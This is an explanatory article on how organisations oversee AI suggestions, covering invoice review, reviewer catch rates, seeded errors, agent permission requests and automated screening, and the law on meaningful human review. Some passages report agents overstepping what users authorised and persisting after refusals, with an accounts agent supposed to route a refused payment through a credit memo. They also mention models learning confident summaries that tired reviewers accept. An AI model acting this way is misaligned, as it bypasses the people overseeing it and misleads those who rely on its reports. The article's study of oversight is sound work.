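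Jin and colleagues, who work at the Singapore bank OCBC, then added outside checks. Software tested whether the print was legible, whether the value was in the usual place for that kind of document, whether the amounts added up, and whether a second model had read the same value. Together, these checks raised the AUROC to 90–99%. If the bank tolerated errors in up to 10% of the accepted values, 49–72% of values could skip review, compared with 0.1–7% when using the models' own confidence. An error rate of 10% would be far too high for payments, and a stricter limit would send more values to a person.

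A model's own confidence scores can work well without outside checks when developers train the model for one narrow job. In *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026), the model's internal probabilities ranked its errors with an AUROC of 92–97%. Of the 2,702 pages that passed a 99% confidence cut-off, 19 were wrong. But for another set of records, confidence in the owners' details almost never reached 99%, so staff had to review nearly every record in full.

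Ranking answers by how doubtful they are works less well on harder questions. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three small open models on calculations from company filings. When a model gave the same answer in all eight attempts, that answer was still wrong 15–23% of the time. For one model, the 20% of answers ranked most doubtful would include 37% of the errors if the model judged its own answers, and 45% if software judged them by reading the model's internal activity. A random 20% would include 20% of the errors. This model got 30% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking could fit only about two thirds of the errors into the 20% reviewed.

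Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. People had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits to bring the combined accuracy of AI and human review up to 76%, but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A company choosing between two models for its invoices should compare both how many errors each model makes and how well it ranks them for review.

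Even an excellent ranking would probably leave the 100-unit invoice among the 800 suggestions nobody reads, because the model never found the second receipt. The separate search for unmatched receipts can send that invoice to a clerk regardless of the model's confidence.

### Sorting by cost, random samples and second reviewers

Confidence ignores what a mistake would cost. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that includes it. Review pays when the chance of an error exceeds the chance that one remains after review, plus the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. If a three-minute review costs €1.50 and catches 85% of errors, this works out as follows:

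minimum chance of error = €1.50 / (0.85 × loss)

For a €40 mistake, review is worthwhile only if the chance of error is at least about 4.4%. The 200 least certain suggestions exceed that on average, even if they contain only 12 errors (6%), but the remaining 800 don't. For a €20,000 payment to the wrong bank account, the minimum is below 0.01%, so no single confidence cut-off can suit both kinds of mistake.

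Whether a reviewer can act on an error matters too. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by the chance of an error, its impact, the effort of review and whether a person could act on it. For example, a suggestion may well be wrong because the warehouse never recorded a delivery, but a clerk who can see only the records would spend three minutes on it and learn nothing. The test was inconclusive. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, the proposed ranking and a ranking by risk alone exposed users to almost the same number of wrong answers. The proposed ranking did better on another measure, but that advantage depended on assumptions about which errors people can act on.

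Choosing which suggestions to review by confidence or cost misses errors where no one expects them. A random sample can catch a few of these. Suppose the ranking has an AUROC of 85% and the clerks spend their ten hours on the 150 least certain suggestions and 50 drawn at random from the rest. About 13 errors would get through, compared with 12 if the clerks reviewed only the least certain suggestions. But the company would learn whether the ranking works. After ten such batches, the clerks should have found about five errors in the random samples, or about 13 if the ranking were no better than chance.

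A company needs much more evidence to stop review altogether. With Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, it would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors before it could be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food assistance programme, shows the value of reviewing unflagged cases too. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met the payment accuracy target if the AI flagged every error it could detect, and 17 met it if the AI flagged 60% of those errors. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the numbers were 27 and 25.

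A second reviewer can catch errors that the first one misses. If two clerks each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%, but they catch fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51.1% of those cells. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting amplifies the errors that most people make.

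The effect of adding a second clerk depends on the voting rule. If one clerk's objection is enough to stop a payment, a second clerk can't let more errors through, though the pair will stop more correct payments. The second clerk should also decide before seeing the first one's answer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images didn't lead to more cancers being detected than having a second person read each case, so second readers are at least a serious alternative to seeded errors.

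Epping and colleagues also tried changing what reviewers expect. On a commercial platform where people label medical images, 20% of the real cases were cancerous. Some people practised on a set with the same share of cancerous images and others on a set where half were cancerous, and both groups got feedback on each image. People who practised on the balanced set missed fewer cancers in the real cases but raised more false alarms. Accounts staff could practise on a similar mix of old invoices at little cost, though nobody has tested this with invoices.

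### Agents that ask permission

An AI agent that works through a case step by step may ask for approval many times. If it asks five times on each of 200 invoices, the clerks face 1,000 requests. Most of the evidence about such requests comes from programmers, who approve them without careful review even though they know the work well.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 they accepted 97%. Most of the requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than growing trust. Better evidence comes from the experiment with testers, who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check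 blocked 89% of the same commands. The two together would have blocked just six more commands than the automated check alone.

Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison. The testers were not working on their own projects, where a deleted file would have mattered to them, so real users may be more careful. Real users do review some requests more closely, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command, and plans come up less often.

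Users also turn off the requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request contained too little information to judge, for instance showing a command but not the files it would change.

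People who stay involved can still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent. They ran tests and inspected its output but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether or not they had found the defects. A clerk makes the same mistake by carefully confirming that 90 × €20 is €1,800 without checking that the 90 and the €20 are correct.

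*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several alternatives to asking every time. The last column applies them to invoices.

| Alternative | What the person does | Weakness | On an invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-allow rule | Approves a type of action once | The rule may cover more than the person had in mind | "May email suppliers" also allows a mistaken credit note request |
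| Plan approval | Approves the plan before work begins | The plan may rest on a false belief | "Pay for the goods received" sounds right until someone finds the second receipt |
| Sandbox | Lets the agent work freely in a closed area | Someone has to set its limits correctly | The agent prepares payments but cannot release them |
| Automated screening | Steps in only when software blocks an action | The software misses some harmful actions | A second model stops a payment that conflicts with a receipt |

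In May 2026, this comparison described automated screening as an academic idea with no commercial use. Anthropic has since made a version of it, called auto mode, the default for most new Claude Code sessions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval, because they change nothing or are easy to reverse. Most other actions go to a separate model, which checks whether the user has authorised them. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

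In an early test, the screening model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Other tools, including GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex, let users approve either a single action or a type of action for a whole session or longer. A refusal may not stop the agent, though. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that the agent kept trying other approaches after several refusals. An accounts agent refused permission to pay €1,800 could likewise try to reach the same result through a credit memo. The refusal therefore has to apply to the outcome, which here is any settlement of the invoice for less than €2,000.

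The invoice agent can search receipts and draft emails without approval. It can also link a receipt to an invoice without approval, if the clerk can undo the link before the evening payment run. The clerk then gets one request per invoice, covering the payment and the message to the supplier, with the evidence attached. Two hundred invoices would produce 200 requests instead of 1,000.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

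Fewer requests might not be enough if reviewing itself erodes the abilities it requires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that when people mostly approve an agent's output, their attention, judgment and skill at the underlying work can all decline. This extends Bainbridge's point about plant operators.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which developers may treat approvals as a sign of good output and train the next model on them. If a tired clerk accepts €1,800, the vendor records it as a success, and the model may learn to write confident summaries that tired clerks accept.

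They group their remedies into six kinds.

| Kind of remedy | Examples from Mitchell and colleagues | On an accounts team |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Record a view before seeing the agent's | Say what happened to the missing units first |
| Decision design | Reserve approval for decisions that need judgment | One request per invoice |
| Behavioural monitoring | Watch for faster reviews with no drop in approvals | Compare review times early and late in the day |
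| Training and exercises | Do the work regularly without AI | Resolve some exceptions without suggestions |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Split the queue between clerks |
| Role design | Keep approval separate from those who gain by it | Drop targets for invoices cleared per hour |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. The remedies come from earlier research and the researchers' own proposals, and nobody has tested them all together.

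Mitchell and colleagues reject the view that the effects are modest and will fade as users adapt, as they did with search engines. They argue that authorising a chain of actions is harder than judging a search result, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. However, their evidence for lasting harm is thin. It includes users' own reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays. The decline among Anthropic's testers occurred within a session, and a break might have reversed it.

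A more practical objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired reader may not use either, and that a better interface cannot shorten a shift. The experiments in which people ignored links and followed contradictory explanations support their argument.

The most ambitious objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues call this an assumption about future systems and note that regulations require oversight now. They also doubt that training on users' preferences can produce such systems, since users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical. But Anthropic's experiment makes the objection harder to answer, because an automated check doesn't have to be perfect to replace a person who catches one dangerous command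 in seven. For routine approvals, it may be better to stop asking people and save their attention for decisions that depend on information the software doesn't have, such as what was said in a phone call to the warehouse.

Those decisions still need people who know the work. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites an MIT paper arguing that verifying well takes experience, which is harder to gain as AI takes over entry-level tasks. *Like drinking from a firehose* (Tate and Yang, 2026) warns that overloaded experts will resign and that companies will replace them with junior staff who trust AI more and sign off faster. Both are plausible warnings about the future, but neither is a measurement of lost skill.

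### Setting the load for an accounts team

None of these studies gives a safe number of reviews per day. The drop after 50 requests concerns programming commands that take seconds to approve, so it shouldn't be used as a limit for invoices. A company can start by calculating how many reviews fit in the time it has. Ten hours a week allows 200 three-minute reviews, or 40 a day, which two clerks could share in sessions of about an hour.

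If the number of suggestions doubles but the clerks' hours don't, each review should still take three minutes. The company can raise the threshold for sending a suggestion to a clerk, add staff or let low-priority exceptions wait. Halving the time per invoice would also keep the queue moving, but the clerks would probably do it by not looking for the second receipt.

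## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers scrutinise suggestions?

A company can give its clerks enough time for each review and still not know how they use that time. Most systems report the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that reviewers accept, because software can log it without a record of which suggestions were right. Suppose three reviewers each handle the same 500 suggestions, 450 of them right and 50 wrong.

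| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 450 | 440 | 414 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 50 | 20 | 46 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| Cases decided correctly | 450 | 470 | 418 |

B and C look the same on a dashboard that shows only acceptance rates. But B rejects 30 of the 50 wrong suggestions, a catch rate of 60%, while C rejects only four, or 8%. C also rejects 8% of the right suggestions, a false rejection rate equal to its catch rate. Rejecting 40 suggestions at random would work about as well, so C shows no ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. If every needless rejection leads to a wrong decision, the company would be better off with A, who accepts everything unread, than with C.

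Managers who worry about rubber-stamping need both rates, because C could easily meet a target for more rejections. They also need enough errors to estimate the rates. With 50 wrong suggestions, B's true catch rate could plausibly lie between 46% and 72%. If B had caught six out of ten, the range would be 31% to 83%.

Drafts are harder to score because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, a language model's output can be partly correct. A company can count statements instead of whole drafts, and calculate the share of false statements that the reviewer removes or corrects. It has to count omissions separately, because an omission leaves no statement to mark as wrong.

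### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Research measures have much the same problem. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether the AI was right in those cases.

The catch rate has a weakness too. If a clerk would have paid €1,800 on the 100-unit invoice without any AI, accepting the suggested €1,800 still counts as overreliance, even though the suggestion changed nothing. Two newer measures avoid this by recording people's own answers before they see the AI's. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which people keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. These measures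 show how the AI affects people's judgment, but they leave out every case in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. The company pays for those mistakes as well, so it still needs the catch rate.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put the difference between B and C into mathematical form. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. They then split the shortfall from the best possible result into two parts:

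reliance loss = (best possible score − best score at this reliance level) / possible gain

discrimination loss = (best score at this reliance level − actual score) / possible gain

The possible gain is the best possible score minus the AI's or the person's score alone, whichever is higher. Suppose a clerk and the AI agree on 400 of 500 invoices and are right about 380 of them. They disagree on the other 100, where the AI is right 70 times and the clerk 30 times. The AI alone therefore gets 450 right, and the clerk alone gets 410. Choosing the right answer in every disagreement would give 480, so the possible gain is 30.

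If the clerk follows the AI in 70 of the 100 disagreements but chooses them at random, about 58 of the 100 decisions will be right, making 438 correct decisions in all. There is no reliance loss, because 70 is the right number of times to follow the AI. The discrimination loss is 42 decisions, or 1.4 times the possible gain. Telling this clerk to be more sceptical would make the results worse. The clerk needs something that separates the 70 cases where the AI is right from the 30 where it is wrong, such as the second receipt.

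Guo and colleagues applied the method to the law school questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People working with AI had scored higher than either people or AI alone, but still far below the best possible score. They followed the AI too often, but this explained little of the shortfall. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, by contrast, the AI was so much better than the participants that even choosing perfectly between their answers and the AI's would have gained almost nothing over the AI alone. An accounts team could be in the same position if its clerks see only the records that the model has already used.

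### Do reviewers improve on the AI alone?

In the example, B decides 20 more cases correctly than the AI would alone, and C decides 32 fewer. Experiments suggest that C's position is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update on generative AI published in October 2026, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The figures below are differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

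| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helps people, but the two together usually do worse than the better one alone. The 2024 analysis found a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people were better than the AI, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better.

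The pattern appears in two tasks from one earlier study, where the AI was right 73% of the time in both. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

The update warrants caution because only 171 of its results included a figure for the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. The two analyses had different findings on explanations, which made no significant difference in the first but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the second. In the update, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat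 this as something to test in new experiments, not as proof of a cause.

The average across experiments is a reason for a company not to assume that its own reviewers help, but it doesn't show whether they do. To find out, the company has to measure the AI alone as well as the AI with review. The money at stake matters as well as accuracy. A reviewer who wrongly overrides the AI on a few €40 decisions but stops one €20,000 payment to a fraudster is still worth having.

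### Finding out which suggestions were wrong

All these measures require someone to establish the right answer. The easiest way is to wait for suppliers to complain, banks to return payments, or colleagues to reopen cases. But people report only the mistakes that hurt them. A supplier underpaid by €200 will probably write, but one overpaid by the same amount may not. Missing reports also make the reviewer look better than they are. If only half of B's 20 accepted errors are ever reported, B appears to have caught 30 out of 40, or 75%.

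A blind second review finds errors that nobody reports. An experienced colleague decides a random sample of closed cases again, without seeing the suggestion or the first decision, and a third person settles disagreements. The sample must include accepted suggestions, because checking only rejected ones reveals good suggestions that were rejected but not bad ones that were accepted. The second reviewer also needs more time or information than the first had, such as time to ring the warehouse. Otherwise, both may overlook the same delivery and make the same mistake.

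In shadow mode, the model runs on live cases and the software records its suggestions without showing them to anyone, so the clerks work as before. Once someone has established the right answers, the company can measure how accurate the clerks and the model each are alone, and see where they disagree. The clerks' own decisions shouldn't be used as the right answers, because every case in which the model was right and the clerk wrong would then count against the model. Penda Health used a version of shadow mode when it recorded alerts for clinicians who couldn't see them, which gave it a baseline for its "left in red" rate. Shadow mode can't show what clerks do when they see a suggestion.

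To compare two page designs, the company can assign invoices or clerks to them at random. Random assignment by invoice needs fewer people, but a clerk who learns from one design to look for split deliveries will also look for them when using the other. Because wrong suggestions are scarce, the test needs many reviews. For a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, the company needs about 100 wrong suggestions per design. That means 1,000 reviews per design if 10% of suggestions are wrong, and 5,000 if 2% are.

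### Seeded errors

A company that can't wait for 100 natural errors can add seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong suggestions inserted under safeguards to test whether reviewers notice them. Because the company already knows the right answer, it can count each one towards the catch rate as soon as a reviewer responds.

Airports have tested their security staff with simulated threats for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a US system that showed staff fictional images of guns and other threats throughout their shifts and recorded their responses. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's audit office, GAO, describes the same method at checkpoints, with fictional items projected onto X-ray images of passengers' real bags. Role players also carried prohibited items through checkpoints. The equivalent for an accounts team would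 be a staged email asking for a change to a supplier's bank details. A testing programme is only useful if someone collects the data, and GAO tracked how many airports had failed to report their projection results between 2009 and 2014.

*Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists "mystery shopping" as an option for checking AI decisions. The organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure that their input is meaningful.

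If a team reviews 200 suggestions a week and one in 50 contains a seeded error, the team will see about 50 seeded errors in three months. That is enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 8%, but not from one of 50%. It gives little information about any individual clerk, who may have seen only half of the errors.

The seeds also have to resemble the model's real mistakes. If they are extra zeros and misspelt names, clerks will catch most of them and the company will overestimate how many hidden deliveries clerks find. Old cases in which the model was wrong make better seeds. Seeding may also keep clerks more alert by exposing them to errors more often. The measured catch rate would then apply only while the seeding continues.

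When an organisation plants errors to test its reviewers, the software must stop any payment or email containing one from leaving the company, whatever the reviewer decides. It must also show the right answer as soon as the reviewer has finished. It should mark the case so that the false figure never reaches the accounts, the model's performance statistics or its training data. The organisation should not plant errors in urgent cases or live conversations with customers, where even a short delay could do harm.

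Planting errors deceives staff, which is an ethical problem. The company can reduce the deception by telling them beforehand that tests take place, roughly how often, and who will see the results. Using the results to discipline individuals would be unfair because each person sees so few planted errors, and it would encourage clerks to reject anything doubtful. Frequent tests could also teach clerks to distrust good suggestions, so the company also needs to monitor how often they reject correct ones. If blind reviews have already shown that clerks miss most errors, planting more would only confirm it, and the time is better spent on fixing the page.

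### What time and edits can show

Software records how long a page stays open. A very short time is evidence that the clerk didn't check the suggestion, since nobody can compare two receipts in one second. A long time is much weaker evidence of scrutiny, because the clerk may have answered the phone or spent three minutes checking arithmetic that was never in doubt. Averages can mislead too. A clerk who spends six minutes on each of ten invoices and two seconds on each of 90 others averages 38 seconds, which looks respectable. The share of approvals made in less time than it takes to read the evidence is a better warning sign. It also helps to record whether the clerk opened the decisive document, if the page doesn't already show it.

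Edits are also weak evidence of scrutiny, since people leave good drafts alone and can edit bad ones without fixing the error. A close match between a draft and the final text doesn't show that the writer used the draft. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, responses from people who had never seen the AI's text had an average similarity to it of 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The average for people who had seen it was 0.68, a gap that could be due to chance. Most of the similarity arose because everyone was writing about the same short story. A company could make the same comparison in shadow mode by having some staff write replies while the model drafts its own out of sight. Only similarity above the level found in those replies is a sign that a draft influenced the writer, and that influence is harmful only when the draft is wrong.

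### When unchecked acceptances become data

Mitchell and colleagues warn against training models on unchecked approvals, and the same warning applies to testing models on them. For example, 10% of the 460 suggestions C accepted were wrong, as were 10% of the 40 C rejected. C's record therefore contains no information about which suggestions were good.

Suppose the company now tests a perfect new model on the same 500 cases and counts the reviewer's final decision as correct.

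| Whose decisions count as correct | Score of the current model | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 100% | 90% |
| Reviewer B | 92% | 94% |
| Reviewer C | 92% | 84% |

Only B's record ranks the two models correctly, and even by that record a perfect model seems to make mistakes in 6% of cases. With A's or C's record, the company would reject the better model because that model doesn't repeat the errors that reviewers let through. A model trained on those records would learn the same errors.

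In an older guide, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, the ICO suggests adding corrected decisions to the training data so that a model makes fewer similar mistakes, which works if the corrections are right. In *Human review*, the ICO warns that reviewers can introduce errors the system would not have made, and asks organisations to log what reviewers did and to be able to review those decisions again.

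A practical solution is to record how the company knows each answer is correct. Decisions confirmed by a blind second reviewer or a later event can serve as test cases, but if a clerk accepted a suggestion in two seconds, the correct answer should be recorded as unknown. This leaves far fewer usable cases, but a few hundred verified ones are enough to compare two models, while relying on thousands of unread approvals may lead the company to rank the worse model higher.

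### What the law asks of a reviewer

The law requires real review of some decisions, even if the company sees little value in it. The main rules in Europe, the UK and California protect individuals, so they don't cover most invoices between companies.

| Rule | What it requires of human review | Business decisions it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output | Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, managing staff, scoring individuals' credit, and pricing life and health insurance | Applies to these uses from 2 December 2027 |
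| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts decisions based solely on automated processing | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A decision without "meaningful human involvement" counts as solely automated | The same kinds of decision | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision-making | A reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision | Lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |

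Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of this tendency. The requirement was to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed it to December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The high-risk list doesn't include invoice matching or financial fraud detection. It does include AI that monitors and evaluates the clerks' performance, which a company should consider before using AI to score their attention.

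Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that seriously affects them, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for someone whom a bank then refused a loan. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A company therefore can't rely on a person's final sign-off if the score has in practice already determined the decision.

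The UK has since loosened its restrictions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with exceptions to a permissive system with safeguards. Companies may now automate many more decisions, but they must tell people about these decisions and let them contest the results. These safeguards apply only when no human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

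The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the most detailed account of that test. The reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, have both the ability to influence the outcome and the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. This applies to every decision about a person. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. A company that reviewed only the lowest-confidence suggestions would have to treat the rest as solely automated. Under the draft, organisations should also record how the reviewer was involved.

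Employers often fail this test without realising it. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software rates job applicants green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review every score but reads mainly the green applications and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button, so two applicants for the same job can receive different kinds of decision.

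According to the older ICO guide, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The same may be true if reviewers can see only the data that the system used. This suggests that spending longer reading that data would not solve the problem.

The UK guidance was still a draft in August 2026. Arnold & Porter expects a later statutory code to carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

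These rules require authority, training, information and actual consideration, but none sets a minimum catch rate. A company can document all four while its reviewers still miss most errors, so a measured catch rate is stronger evidence of real review than a policy that requires review.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica described a review process that seems to have involved little actual review. Cigna, a large US health insurer, used software called PxDx to check whether the company accepted the tests and procedures on a claim for the diagnosis given. If it didn't, the claim went to a company doctor to be turned down. US insurers generally need a doctor's judgment to refuse a claim on medical grounds.

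Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This took about 100 hours in total, whereas one minute per claim would have taken 5,000. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed off denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." The doctors had the qualifications and formal authority to decide otherwise, but at that speed they couldn't have opened a patient's file.

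Cigna called ProPublica's reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It has also said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that uses no AI and is meant to pay routine claims faster, and that nobody is denied care because the reviews take place after treatment. However, a patient whose claim is rejected after treatment can still be billed for it. Whether PxDx uses AI matters little here, because a reviewer can approve a fixed rule's output as mechanically as a language model's.

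The speed of the denials doesn't show how many were wrong, since a rule that matches codes could be right nearly every time. A low number of appeals would be weak evidence that the denials were right, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, according to an internal document reported by ProPublica. To find the real number of errors, doctors would have to review a random sample of the denied claims blind, with the patients' files and the time to read them.
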